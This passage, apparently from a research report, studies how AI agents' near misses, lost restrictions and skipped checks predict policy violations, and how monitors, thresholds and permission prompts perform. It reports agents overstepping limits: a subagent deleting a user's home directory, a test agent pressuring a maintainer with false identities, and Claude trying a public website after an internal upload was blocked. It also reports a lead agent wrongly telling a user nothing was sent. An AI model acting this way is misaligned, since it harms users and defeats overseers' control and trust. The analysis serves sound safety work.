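Suppose a customer asks to move to a later flight. The rules allow this only if the new flight's status is "available", so the code for this rule calls the flight-status tool and checks the result. The detector runs this code at the point in the trace where the agent changed the booking, but it looks for the status in the agent's earlier tool results instead of querying the airline's system. If no earlier result contains the status and the final database is still correct, the run counts as a near miss.

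They gave six models 50 tasks each and ran every task four times.

| Model | Runs that changed data | Near misses, as a share of those runs | Violations, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 8.4% | 20.7% |

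The agents skipped the flight-status lookup most often. They also tended to charge or refund the payment method from the original booking without checking that it was still valid. Qwen's low figure is misleading because Qwen changed data in many runs where it shouldn't have, which makes near misses a smaller share.

The measured near-miss rate depends heavily on the detector. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7%. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but more than half of its flags were wrong. Its flags gave rates of 17% and 20% for the same two agents. A company that changes its detector could therefore see its near-miss rate more than double even if its agents' behavior stays the same.

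Rates also depend on the unit counted. The figures in *PolicyGuide* are shares of individual changes and cover only runs that ended correctly. A plain agent was missing at least one required lookup for 25.4% of its changes in the airline service and 47.6% in retail. With the PolicyGuide system, which steers an agent through the whole procedure, the shares fell to 15.6% and 34.7%. These rates are higher than the ones in the table partly because Rabinovich and colleagues include failed runs in the denominator, though failed runs can't contain a near miss under their definition.

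Both methods check whether the agent looked up information before making a change, so they miss checks it skipped afterwards. In one airline run in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), the agent cancelled a booking and got full marks on the benchmark, although it never fetched the booking again to confirm the cancellation had worked. The cancellation could have failed without an error message, leaving the customer with the booking.

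Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's near-miss rate and its violation rate. GPT-5-chat had the most near misses and the fewest violations. The correlation across the six models, calculated from the published rates, is −0.57, but it is +0.25 without GPT-5-chat, so whether more near misses go with fewer or more violations depends on that one model.

The definition of a near miss contributes to this. Suppose an agent skips the required lookup for 20 of 100 cancellations. If 15 of those customers happen to qualify, the agent has 15 near misses and 5 violations. If only 5 qualify the next month, it has 5 near misses and 15 violations, although it skipped just as many lookups. Near misses have fallen by two thirds while violations have tripled. The number of skipped lookups, whatever their outcome, is a better basis for a forecast:

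expected violations = changes × share with a skipped lookup × share of those that the rule forbids

In the first month, this is 100 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 5. The company can estimate the last factor, 0.25, by checking a sample of skipped cases against its database. The forecast fails if the agent skips lookups mainly in easy cases, or if the customers change.

### Lost restrictions in teams of agents

Xu and colleagues tested how well a user's restrictions hold up when work is delegated, using 600 tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task combines work the user wants done with an average of about three actions that need the user's approval first, and the agents have the tools for both. Nobody attacks the system, so the only pressure on the agents is the ordinary tendency to finish the job.

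The study compared nine arrangements: a single agent, four networks of equal agents, and four hierarchies in which supervisors pass work down to agents with tools. It tested each with six choices of models, and with and without two defences, for a total of 90,000 runs. A program detected violations by matching each call against the list of reserved actions. A language model looked for lost restrictions. Measured against human labels, the model found 83% of the lost restrictions, and 96% of its flags were correct.

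Without a defence, single agents took a forbidden action in 0.4% of runs, networks of equals in 0.7% and hierarchies in 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed every required step more often, in 97.1% of runs compared with about 86% for the others. Going from one level of supervisors to three raised violations from 2.7% to 19.8%, but restrictions did not get lost more often. Over 70% of those losses happened at the first handoff, regardless of depth. The deeper hierarchies had more agents with tools and made several times as many tool calls, so there were more chances for an agent to take a forbidden action. The study design can't separate the effect of these differences from that of depth itself.

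A near miss in this study is a run with a lost restriction and no violation. The paper gives the rates of lost restrictions and violations but not how often both occurred in one run, so the near-miss rate is only known within a range. These are the results for the deepest hierarchy:

| Model | Restriction lost | Violation | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.2% | 26.2% | 0–9.2% |
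| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.3% | 33.5% | 0–1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 2.7% | 15.3% | 0–2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 23.0% | 0–1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 1.0% | 49.5–50.5% |

Lost restrictions would be a poor warning sign for most of these systems. With Gemini, a monitor that flagged every lost restriction would catch at most 1 in 23 violations, because nearly all violations happened while the restriction was still in place. With Sol, the same monitor might catch every violation, but no more than 1 in 50 of its warnings would be followed by a violation. Across all eight team arrangements, Sol had near misses in at least a third of runs and violations in at most 1.5%.

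Across the forty combinations of five models and eight arrangements, lost restrictions and violations had a weak negative correlation (r = −0.26), but without Sol the correlation is +0.38. Within individual models, it ranges from +0.98 for GPT-5.4 Nano to −0.54 for Sol. A buyer therefore can't conclude that the system with fewer lost restrictions is safer, though a rise in lost restrictions within the same system may be informative for some models. These correlations are calculated from the published percentages and don't appear in the paper.

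The exact figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. For Qwen, the percentages imply about 55 lost restrictions, but a separate count of where the losses happened gives 733. For Sol, the counts imply about 200 tasks per arrangement instead of 600, so a violation rate of 1.0% is two runs.

### What the correlation leaves open about single runs

A correlation between systems doesn't show whether a run that loses its restriction is more dangerous than another run of the same system. Here are two invented systems with 100 runs each:

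| System | Violations after losing the restriction | Violations with the restriction intact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 50 runs (4%) | 0 of 50 runs (0%) |
| B | 2 of 2 runs (100%) | 18 of 98 runs (18%) |

In both system A and system B, a lost restriction makes a violation more likely, even though A loses far more restrictions than B and has far fewer violations. Someone watching a run of system B should therefore take a lost restriction very seriously, although comparing the two systems would make it look like a good sign.

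One trace described by Xu and colleagues shows the effect within a single run. A school had asked for a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review the packet before anything was sent. The lead agent passed this condition to two supervisors. One of them forwarded an empty message to its two workers, and both sent the record to the school. The other branch kept the condition and stopped at a draft. The lead agent then told the user that nothing had been sent. Xu and colleagues chose this trace as an illustration, so it shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is.

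The test with mixed teams is stronger evidence. It uses Sol as the lead agent and Nano, a cheaper model, for the workers. The figures are averages over the four hierarchies.

| Lead agent | Workers | Restriction lost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Nano | Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Sol | Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |

Sol drops restrictions when it delegates, but Sol workers seldom violate the missing restrictions. Nano workers do so much more often. A company that uses Sol throughout could see little reason to worry in its violation rate. If it then switched to Nano workers to save money, it could find violations in a quarter of its runs. A high near-miss rate would have shown that the system depended on its workers' restraint. That restraint can also fail in practice. Xu and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which a Sol agent was asked to clean up one project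 folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.

The defences also show that the information should be kept separately rather than passed from agent to agent. One defence compares every call with rules that a separate agent draws up from the user's original request. It cut violations with every choice of models, from 12.5% to 2.0% for the mixed team, and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The other passes the rules from agent to agent, and each agent may tighten them. It stopped nearly all violations, but the agents tightened the rules so much that it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required.

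### Removing a restriction on purpose

A controlled experiment can show whether a correlation is causal. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) controlled three conditions in each run: whether the agent kept its restrictions, whether a tool for a forbidden action was available, and whether the agent was under pressure to finish. The agent always had a legitimate task that it could finish within the rules.

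The study removed the restrictions by leaving them out of a summary, which resembles ordinary practice. When a run becomes too long for a model to process, the software around the model often replaces the history with a summary. For the purchasing agent, the summary might read "three quotes received, chairs still to order" and leave out "wait for the manager's approval". Five models worked through six kinds of task in every combination, for 1,200 runs in total.

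| Restrictions | Tool for a forbidden action | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Not available | 0% |
| Kept | Available | 9.3% |
| Removed | Not available | 0% |
| Removed | Available | 55.0% |

The two zeros follow from the study's design, since an agent can't take an action that doesn't exist. Removing the restrictions raised the violation rate about sixfold, from 9.3% to 55.0%. Because the researchers chose which runs lost the restrictions, the removal must have caused the difference. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% among runs with no restrictions and an available tool.

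The same counts show how well three simple warnings would have worked:

| Warn when | Violations caught | Warnings followed by a violation | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restrictions are missing | 85% | 28% | 43% |
| A forbidden action is available | 100% | 32% | 40% |
| Both | 85% | 55% | 13% |

This calculation uses the published rates from an experiment in which half of the runs had each condition. Where restrictions are seldom lost, a smaller share of the warnings would be correct. Combining the conditions should still improve the warnings in other settings, because a missing restriction matters little if the agent has no way to take the restricted action. For the same reason, adding one supplier payment tool can make a harmless handoff dangerous.

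Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of task, always with pressure and an available tool. Without the restrictions, agents committed a violation in 62% of 250 runs, with rates ranging from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. With the restrictions restored, they committed none in 250 runs. Summarizing did not cause violations by itself. In four of the ten kinds of task, agents committed no violations in 100 runs when the summary included the restrictions, but committed them in 87% of runs when the summary left them out. The researchers picked those four because violations were frequent there, so 87% is higher than a typical rate.

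The experiment doesn't measure how often real summaries omit restrictions, since the researchers left them out deliberately. It also conflicts with a simple reading of the Gemini results above, where violations were common although the restriction was usually intact. An agent may ignore a rule it still has, especially at the bottom of a hierarchy. Even so, a good time for a check is when software writes a summary, because a program can compare it with the original restrictions and restore any that are missing. In these tests the forbidden action became available only later in the run, so the check would have left some time before a violation was possible.

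### Heinrich's ratio

Safety engineers have argued for almost a century about whether small events predict large ones. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company published a ratio that still appears as a pyramid on safety posters. For every accident that causes a major injury, he wrote, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many managers concluded that they could estimate the number of serious accidents by counting harmless ones, and that preventing harmless ones would reduce serious ones in proportion.

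The safety consultant Fred Manuele later pointed out that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's records are not available, and that Heinrich described the accidents differently in different editions of his book. A single ratio is also implausible because some kinds of accidents are deadlier than others. A company could halve its minor injuries by buying gloves and still have just as many deaths from falls. At BP's Texas City refinery, managers took a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. But that rate didn't measure the risk of overfilling a tower, which caused an explosion there in March 2005 that killed 15 people.

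Airline safety data offer a closer parallel to the negative correlation between lost restrictions and violations. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared US carriers in the 1990s and found that those with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. This may be because more careful airlines report more of their incidents.

The agent studies don't support a fixed ratio either. Sol had roughly 70 lost restrictions for every run with a violation, while Gemini had about four violating runs for every lost restriction. In the airline tests, violations outnumbered near misses for all six models, the reverse of Heinrich's pyramid. In later editions, Heinrich applied his ratio only to accidents of the same kind. That version is easier to defend because it compares events that start the same way but have different outcomes.

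### Estimating crashes from close encounters

Traffic researchers use a more careful method to estimate crash risk from close calls. At a junction, they measure the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. A gap of zero is a collision. Engineers may wait years for enough serious crashes to study at one junction, but a camera can record hundreds of short gaps there in a week.

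Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, describes how quickly such events thin out towards zero. Let u be the gap below which an encounter counts as close, and let σ and ξ describe the size and shape of the shortfalls below u. Then

chance that a close encounter is a crash = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is near zero, this becomes e^(−u/σ), where σ is the average shortfall. Suppose a junction has 1,000 encounters a month with gaps below 2 seconds, and the gaps are on average 0.25 seconds short of that threshold. The chance of a crash is e^(−2/0.25) = e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000 per encounter, so the junction should have a crash roughly every three months. If the average shortfall were 0.3 seconds, it should have more than one a month. An error of 0.05 seconds in measuring the average shortfall would therefore change the forecast almost fourfold.

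Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tested the method in 2006 at junctions with traffic lights in Indiana. Their estimates showed a promising relationship with past crash records, though with a lot of uncertainty.

The method assumes that a crash is a slightly worse version of a close encounter. This is reasonable when drivers misjudge a gap by varying amounts, but less so when a driver has fallen asleep. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which filmed American drivers for about a year, recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. It counted a near-crash only if someone had to brake or swerve hard, so a driver who never reacts would add only to the crash count.

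The method could suit a limit on amounts if the agent keeps requesting orders without checking its budget. The monitor would have to use the totals the agent requests, because the policy check caps actual spending at $500. Once the agent learns to check its budget first, many days may end at $480 or $490, and a formula fitted to those totals would forecast violations that the agent is avoiding. The method doesn't work for a lost restriction or a skipped lookup, because neither has a gap that shrinks towards zero as the agent nears a violation.

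### Accident precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has assessed events of this kind at nuclear power stations since 1979. It estimates how likely each event was to end in damage to the reactor core, given what had already gone wrong. Analysts enter the actual failures into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. If two independent backups remained and each fails once in 100 attempts, the chance of both failing is 1 in 10,000. The programme classes an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least about 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

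The best-known example predates the programme. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A water-level reading misled the operators, and they cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at about 9% power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor had been at nearly full power, and part of the core melted because more than two hours passed before anyone closed off the valve.

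The first event was informative because it followed the same causal path as the second but stopped before the end. This suggests that for agents, too, a near miss helps predict a violation when the same cause would have produced the violation had one more thing gone wrong. An agent that cancels bookings without looking up their age will eventually cancel one that is too old, but its skipped lookups don't help predict whether it will exceed its spending limit.

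The nuclear method also gives a way to weight near misses:

weight = chance that the agent takes the forbidden action × chance that the policy check misses it

Suppose a worker agent receives a payment job without the condition that the user must approve it. If the worker has no payment tool, the event gets a weight of zero. If it has one, the 55% from the experiment with missing restrictions is a possible starting value. A check that misses 1 in 100 forbidden calls would reduce the weight to 0.0055. Without a check, the weight stays at 0.55, so one unchecked event deserves as much attention as 100 checked ones. Sol's many lost restrictions would get low weights as long as its workers were also Sol, but much higher weights if the workers were switched to Nano.

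These weights are harder to estimate for agents than for pumps and valves, because a new model can suddenly change an agent's behaviour, whereas a pump's failure rate changes slowly. Safeguards may also fail together. If the policy check is a language model that reads the same incomplete handoff as the worker, it may approve the payment for the same reason the worker requests it. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would then greatly underestimate the risk.

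### Reporting near misses

A single company may see too few serious near misses to estimate anything, so there is a case for pooling them across companies. On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their limits. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces to an executive order. The practices mainly concern companies that train and test advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says they especially concern agents that are not yet public and run with reduced safeguards.

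The practices described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* cover both control incidents and near misses. A control incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident, but where one was close to happening or a reasonable operator could have foreseen one. Under these practices, companies should first meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share information about both with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.

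Several of the other practices would make near misses easier to study. Companies should:

- define the intended boundary and scope of action for each agent
- keep time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did
- preserve rejected actions and tool calls where an investigation needs them
- look for the same failure in similar agents
- check that stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it

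The definition fits some of the purchasing agent's situations better than others. Having $90 left doesn't fit, because it is ordinary work and presents no risk of a significant uninstructed action. A skipped lookup might count if the possible damage is large enough. A lost restriction fits well when the worker has a payment tool. A refused attempt to pay a supplier without approval also fits well, although it is not a near miss in the narrower sense needed for early warning.

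"Uninstructed" also rules out actions directed by an attacker. If text planted in a supplier's quote leads the agent to request a forbidden payment, the payment counts as instructed under the practices, so a check that stops it has not prevented a control incident. This matches the condition about causal paths, since a count that mixed attacks with an agent's own mistakes would predict neither well. But a company often can't tell at first whether an action came from an attack or a mistake, so it should record both.

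People also disagree about whether a near miss means nearly breaking a rule or nearly causing harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, discusses tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The article presents the case as a near miss because investigators found no harm, but the agent had already violated its permissions by contacting the maintainer. The tests allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a rate for ordinary products.

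The article proposes a common record for such events, listing the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, the evidence, how the event was detected and contained, any effects on others and the conditions for restarting. Predicting violations would also require recording the total number of runs and which safeguards were still working. Ten events in 122 runs need a very different response from ten in a million, and a near miss that only an alert maintainer stopped is more serious than one with three working checks still in place.

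The airline figures also illustrate another weakness of voluntary reports. A company that examines every handoff will report more near misses than one that never looks, and a public comparison would make it look worse. The European cybersecurity law NIS 2 also leaves near-miss reports voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine what companies need to share about AI incidents, including technical evidence and context, and to adapt its main incident-response guide. It is considering a separate part of that guide for malfunctions and unintended actions that don't involve a break-in by an outsider.

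## Where should the warning threshold lie, and who should receive the warning?

A company that has estimated the risk of a violation, from its own near misses or from other companies' reports, still has to choose the level of risk at which its monitor warns someone. Let p be the probability of a violation, L the loss it would cause, r the chance that a warning would prevent it and C the cost of the interruption. A warning is worth sending when

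p · r · L > C, which is the same as p > C / (r · L)

Suppose a violation would cost $1,000, a manager who gets a warning prevents half of the violations, and reading each warning takes $10 of the manager's time. The threshold is then a violation probability of 10 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 2%. If a violation cost $10,000, the threshold would be 0.2%.

If a complete policy check covers the limit, L is the loss from a refusal, such as the desk top without legs, and p is the probability of a refusal. A monitor that measures only headroom doesn't provide p, but the company can estimate it from how often past runs with the same headroom went on to a violation or a refusal.

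The rule assumes that r stays the same however many warnings the manager gets. If frequent false alarms make the manager careless and r falls to 5%, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%.

### Rare violations

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of violations with a false alarm rate of 12%, roughly the figures published for SafetyDrift. In 10,000 runs with 100 violations, it gives 95 true warnings and 1,188 false ones, so only about 7% of its warnings are true. The same monitor looks very different when violations are more or less common:

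| Violations in 10,000 runs | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 600 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,080 | 47% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,188 | 7% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,199 | 0.8% |

About half of SafetyDrift's traces contained a violation. A company might expect nine in ten warnings to be true based on such a test, but could find that only one in 14 is true in ordinary work if there are 100 violations in 10,000 runs. For half of the warnings to be true at that violation rate, the monitor would need a false alarm rate below 1%.

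Warnings can be worth sending even if only 7% of them are correct. At $10 each, the 1,283 warnings cost $12,830. If managers prevent half of the 95 violations, they save $47,500, but if they prevent one in 20, they save only $4,750. Even when the total savings exceed the total cost, the company should drop any warning whose individual risk is below the threshold.

A slower second check can remove most false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that approves a coding agent's commands in place of the user. A quick yes/no filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. A second pass, which reasons before answering and checks only flagged actions, cut this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to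 30%.

The two-stage design also uses less computing. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the extra computing for a different set of safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flags.

### Repeated checks

A monitor that checks after every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the chance is 1% at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. In practice the figure is usually lower, because one harmless oddity may set off several alarms in the same run. A rate of 0.05% per step would keep a 100-step run below 5%, but the monitor would catch fewer real near-misses, and to choose that rate the company would have to know the run's length in advance.

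Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate however often the monitor checks. They work like a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair or unfavourable games and can't go into debt. The chance that this gambler ever holds $20 is at most 1 in 20. The monitor likewise starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by some factor after each step. The factors must average no more than 1 when nothing is wrong. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that

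chance of a false alarm at any time ≤ α, if the alarm level is 1/α

For a false alarm limit of α = 5%, the alarm level is 20. Suppose agents skip a required lookup on 10% of steps in ordinary runs and on 30% of steps in runs that end in a violation, independently from step to step. A skipped lookup multiplies the evidence by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and any other step multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. If the evidence starts at 1, three skipped lookups in a row bring it to 27 and trigger the alarm. Because these factors average 1 in an ordinary run, the 5% limit holds whether the run lasts ten steps or 10,000.

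This simple version reacts slowly after a good start. Ten careful steps reduce the evidence to 0.08, and the agent could then skip five lookups in a row without an alarm. Cao and colleagues, whose October 2026 work applies such tests to learned barrier functions, have a way round this. Their barrier rises as a system approaches danger, and while it is valid it should not rise on average. After each step, the monitor multiplies the evidence by

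1 + λ · (change in the barrier)

Here λ is the size of the bet. The monitor sets it from recent changes, and sets it to zero while the barrier has mostly been falling, so a calm period doesn't reduce the evidence already accumulated.

They tried the monitor on a robot arm with deliberate faults, such as commands rotated by 90 degrees or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its safe area in 83 of 180 faulty runs. That number fell to 19 when the alarm stopped the arm automatically. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs.

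This result used an "impatient" setting, which lowers the alarm threshold early in the run. By their formula, this raises the guaranteed upper limit on the false alarm rate from 10% to about 27%. With the standard setting, 22% of faulty runs still became unsafe, compared with 11% with the impatient setting. Under some faults, the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

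The alarm means that the barrier no longer fits the robot's behaviour, but it doesn't directly predict a violation. Such a test would suit an agent whose learned risk score may be outdated after a model change.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to predict whether a language-model agent will give a wrong answer. The method has to estimate the factors from past runs, so Ville's guarantee no longer holds exactly. Instead, it calibrates the alarm level on past successful runs, much as conformal prediction does. In one question-answering test, with a very loose target of at most 40% false alarms, a plain threshold on the score caught 84% of failing runs but wrongly flagged 60% of successful ones. *E-valuator* caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones.

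An anytime-valid test limits the chance of a false alarm across all the steps of one run, but false alarms still add up across runs. With a 5% limit per run, 10,000 safe runs can produce 500 false alarms. Cao and colleagues point out that a company can divide one error budget among all its runs. For 10,000 runs, the alarm level would then be 200,000 instead of 20, and the agent in the example would have to skip 12 lookups in a row before the test raised an alarm.

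### Separate on and off thresholds

A measure that hovers around its threshold can also trigger the same alarm repeatedly. Suppose the purchasing agent has $105 left, or 21% of its budget, and the monitor warns below 20%. The agent reserves $10 for an order, which leaves 19%, then cancels the order and returns to 21%. If it does this three times, the monitor sends three warnings.

Engineers prevent repeated warnings from a fluctuating reading by setting a lower threshold for switching the alarm on and a higher one for switching it off, as in a thermostat. If the warning starts when less than 20% of the budget remains and ends only above 30%, the agent triggers one warning, which lasts until the budget resets or somebody raises it. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the ordinary fluctuations. But while the warning is on, a decline from 19% to 2% triggers no new warning, so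 the monitor needs another threshold, for example at 5%.

### How people respond to frequent alarms

In a 1995 laboratory study, James Bliss and colleagues gave volunteers a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten volunteers responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If managers did the same with the 1,283 warnings in the earlier example, they would respond to about 95 of them, and only seven of those would be true.

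Hospital staff show a similar pattern. In a 2017 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses caring for 100 children and timed their responses to 11,745 monitor alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 required action. The typical response time rose from about six minutes in the second hour of a shift to 14 minutes in the eighth. Nurses responded about twice as fast when the child had already had an alarm that needed treatment. The researchers only observed the nurses, so tiredness or other work may explain part of the delay.

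Frequent false alarms don't always have this effect. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision alerts at five American air traffic control centres in 2009. About 45% were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to the true ones. They could see the aircraft on their own screens and often acted before the alert. A supervisor who gets a message reading "risk: high" has no independent view of what the agent is doing, so the warning should include the evidence for it.

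### Permission prompts

The most recent data come from coding agents, many of which ask the user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one ordinary prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command.

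Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison also leaves out how often the testers and the check would block a harmless command.

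Since testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early on, sending fewer prompts would not be enough, and the content of the prompts matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Users seem to examine a prompt more carefully when they can judge what it asks. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, though they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

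Too many prompts can also lead users to loosen permissions, as Michael and Roesner warn. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. About half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allow almost anything. False alarms can therefore lead to a wider permission boundary from then on.

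A monitor shouldn't learn its threshold from past approvals. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. Experienced users may balance automation and oversight better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often.

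Another option is to remove the need for prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. This works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

### When a near miss reassures

People who do read a warning may draw the wrong conclusion from it. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked volunteers to judge the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, volunteers decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through bad weather. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to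 drive on, although the stated odds of damage were the same.

In later work on hurricanes with Matthew Cronin, they found that people became complacent when they heard that a house had escaped damage, but not when the description stressed how close the house had come to being damaged.

A manager who reads "closed at $490 of $500" every evening for a month may likewise conclude that $500 is a comfortable limit. The manager is less likely to take the result as good news if the report reads "Closed at $490; an ordinary $80 order would have failed." When an agent skips a lookup, the report should note that the customer happened to qualify and include how many customers don't.

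### Telling the agent how much is left

A warning to the agent adds almost no overhead and arrives before its next action, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed web-search agents how many tool calls they had used and how many they had left. With a limit of ten calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%, but the agent also moved closer to the limit, making 8.48 searches per question instead of 7.87.

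The agent seems to treat its limit as a target. However, the message also urged it to make the best use of its resources, so the number alone may not be the cause. A company that tells its purchasing agent "$90 left" should add that the agent doesn't need to spend it.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful test, in which agents repaired short programs under a limit on tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Some agents got a sentence stating the limit, while others got an unrelated sentence of similar length as a placebo. Each row of the table covers 544 runs.

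| What the agent knew | Tasks solved | Runs stopped at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the limit | 53.5% | 47% |
| An unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 39% |
| The limit | 57.9% | 42% |

The unrelated sentence helped at least as much as stating the limit. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral message in its place, with agents solving 58.0% of tasks with the countdown and 58.7% with the message. Liu and colleagues compared their tracker with no added text, so part of their gain could come from adding any text at all.

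In another condition, Nabi and colleagues stated a limit of 1,532 tokens but didn't enforce it. The agents used 9,281 on average, about six times the limit. The warning therefore can't replace the policy check.

These agents had little chance to save tokens, because the limit allowed only about two attempts at each task and a model has trouble counting its own tokens. An agent that places orders can add up dollars and choose a cheaper supplier, so a spending warning may work better. The main results also come from one fairly small open model.

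Agents are also bad at estimating how much more budget they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed the runs of five larger models and asked each model at every turn to estimate how much more budget it would need or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. On runs that ended in failure, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last 20%.

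For total spending in a warehouse simulation, projecting the present rate of use was often about as accurate as the model's own estimate. A program should therefore calculate the time left before the limit and leave the agent to decide how to respond. The models' predictions of failure are still useful. Stopping a run once the model predicted that it could not succeed saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failing runs and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

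An agent that is following an attacker's instructions won't correct itself when warned, and the warning may help the attacker stay just below the threshold. Telling an agent its remaining budget reveals little compared with telling it the monitor's suspicion rating for its behaviour.

### Choosing the recipient

The third possible recipient is a program that slows the agent or narrows its permissions. It acts quickly and doesn't get tired, but each false alarm means some work doesn't get done, as in the household runs that ProbGuard halted. An agent may also look for a way around the restriction. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website. A program that blocks one route should therefore block similar ones.

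| Recipient | Speed | Cost of a false alarm | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Before its next action | A little text | It ignores the warning or uses up what is left |
| A program that restricts the agent | A second or less | Delayed or lost work | It acts on a wrong score, or the agent finds another route |
| A person | Minutes to hours | Time and attention | They approve out of habit |

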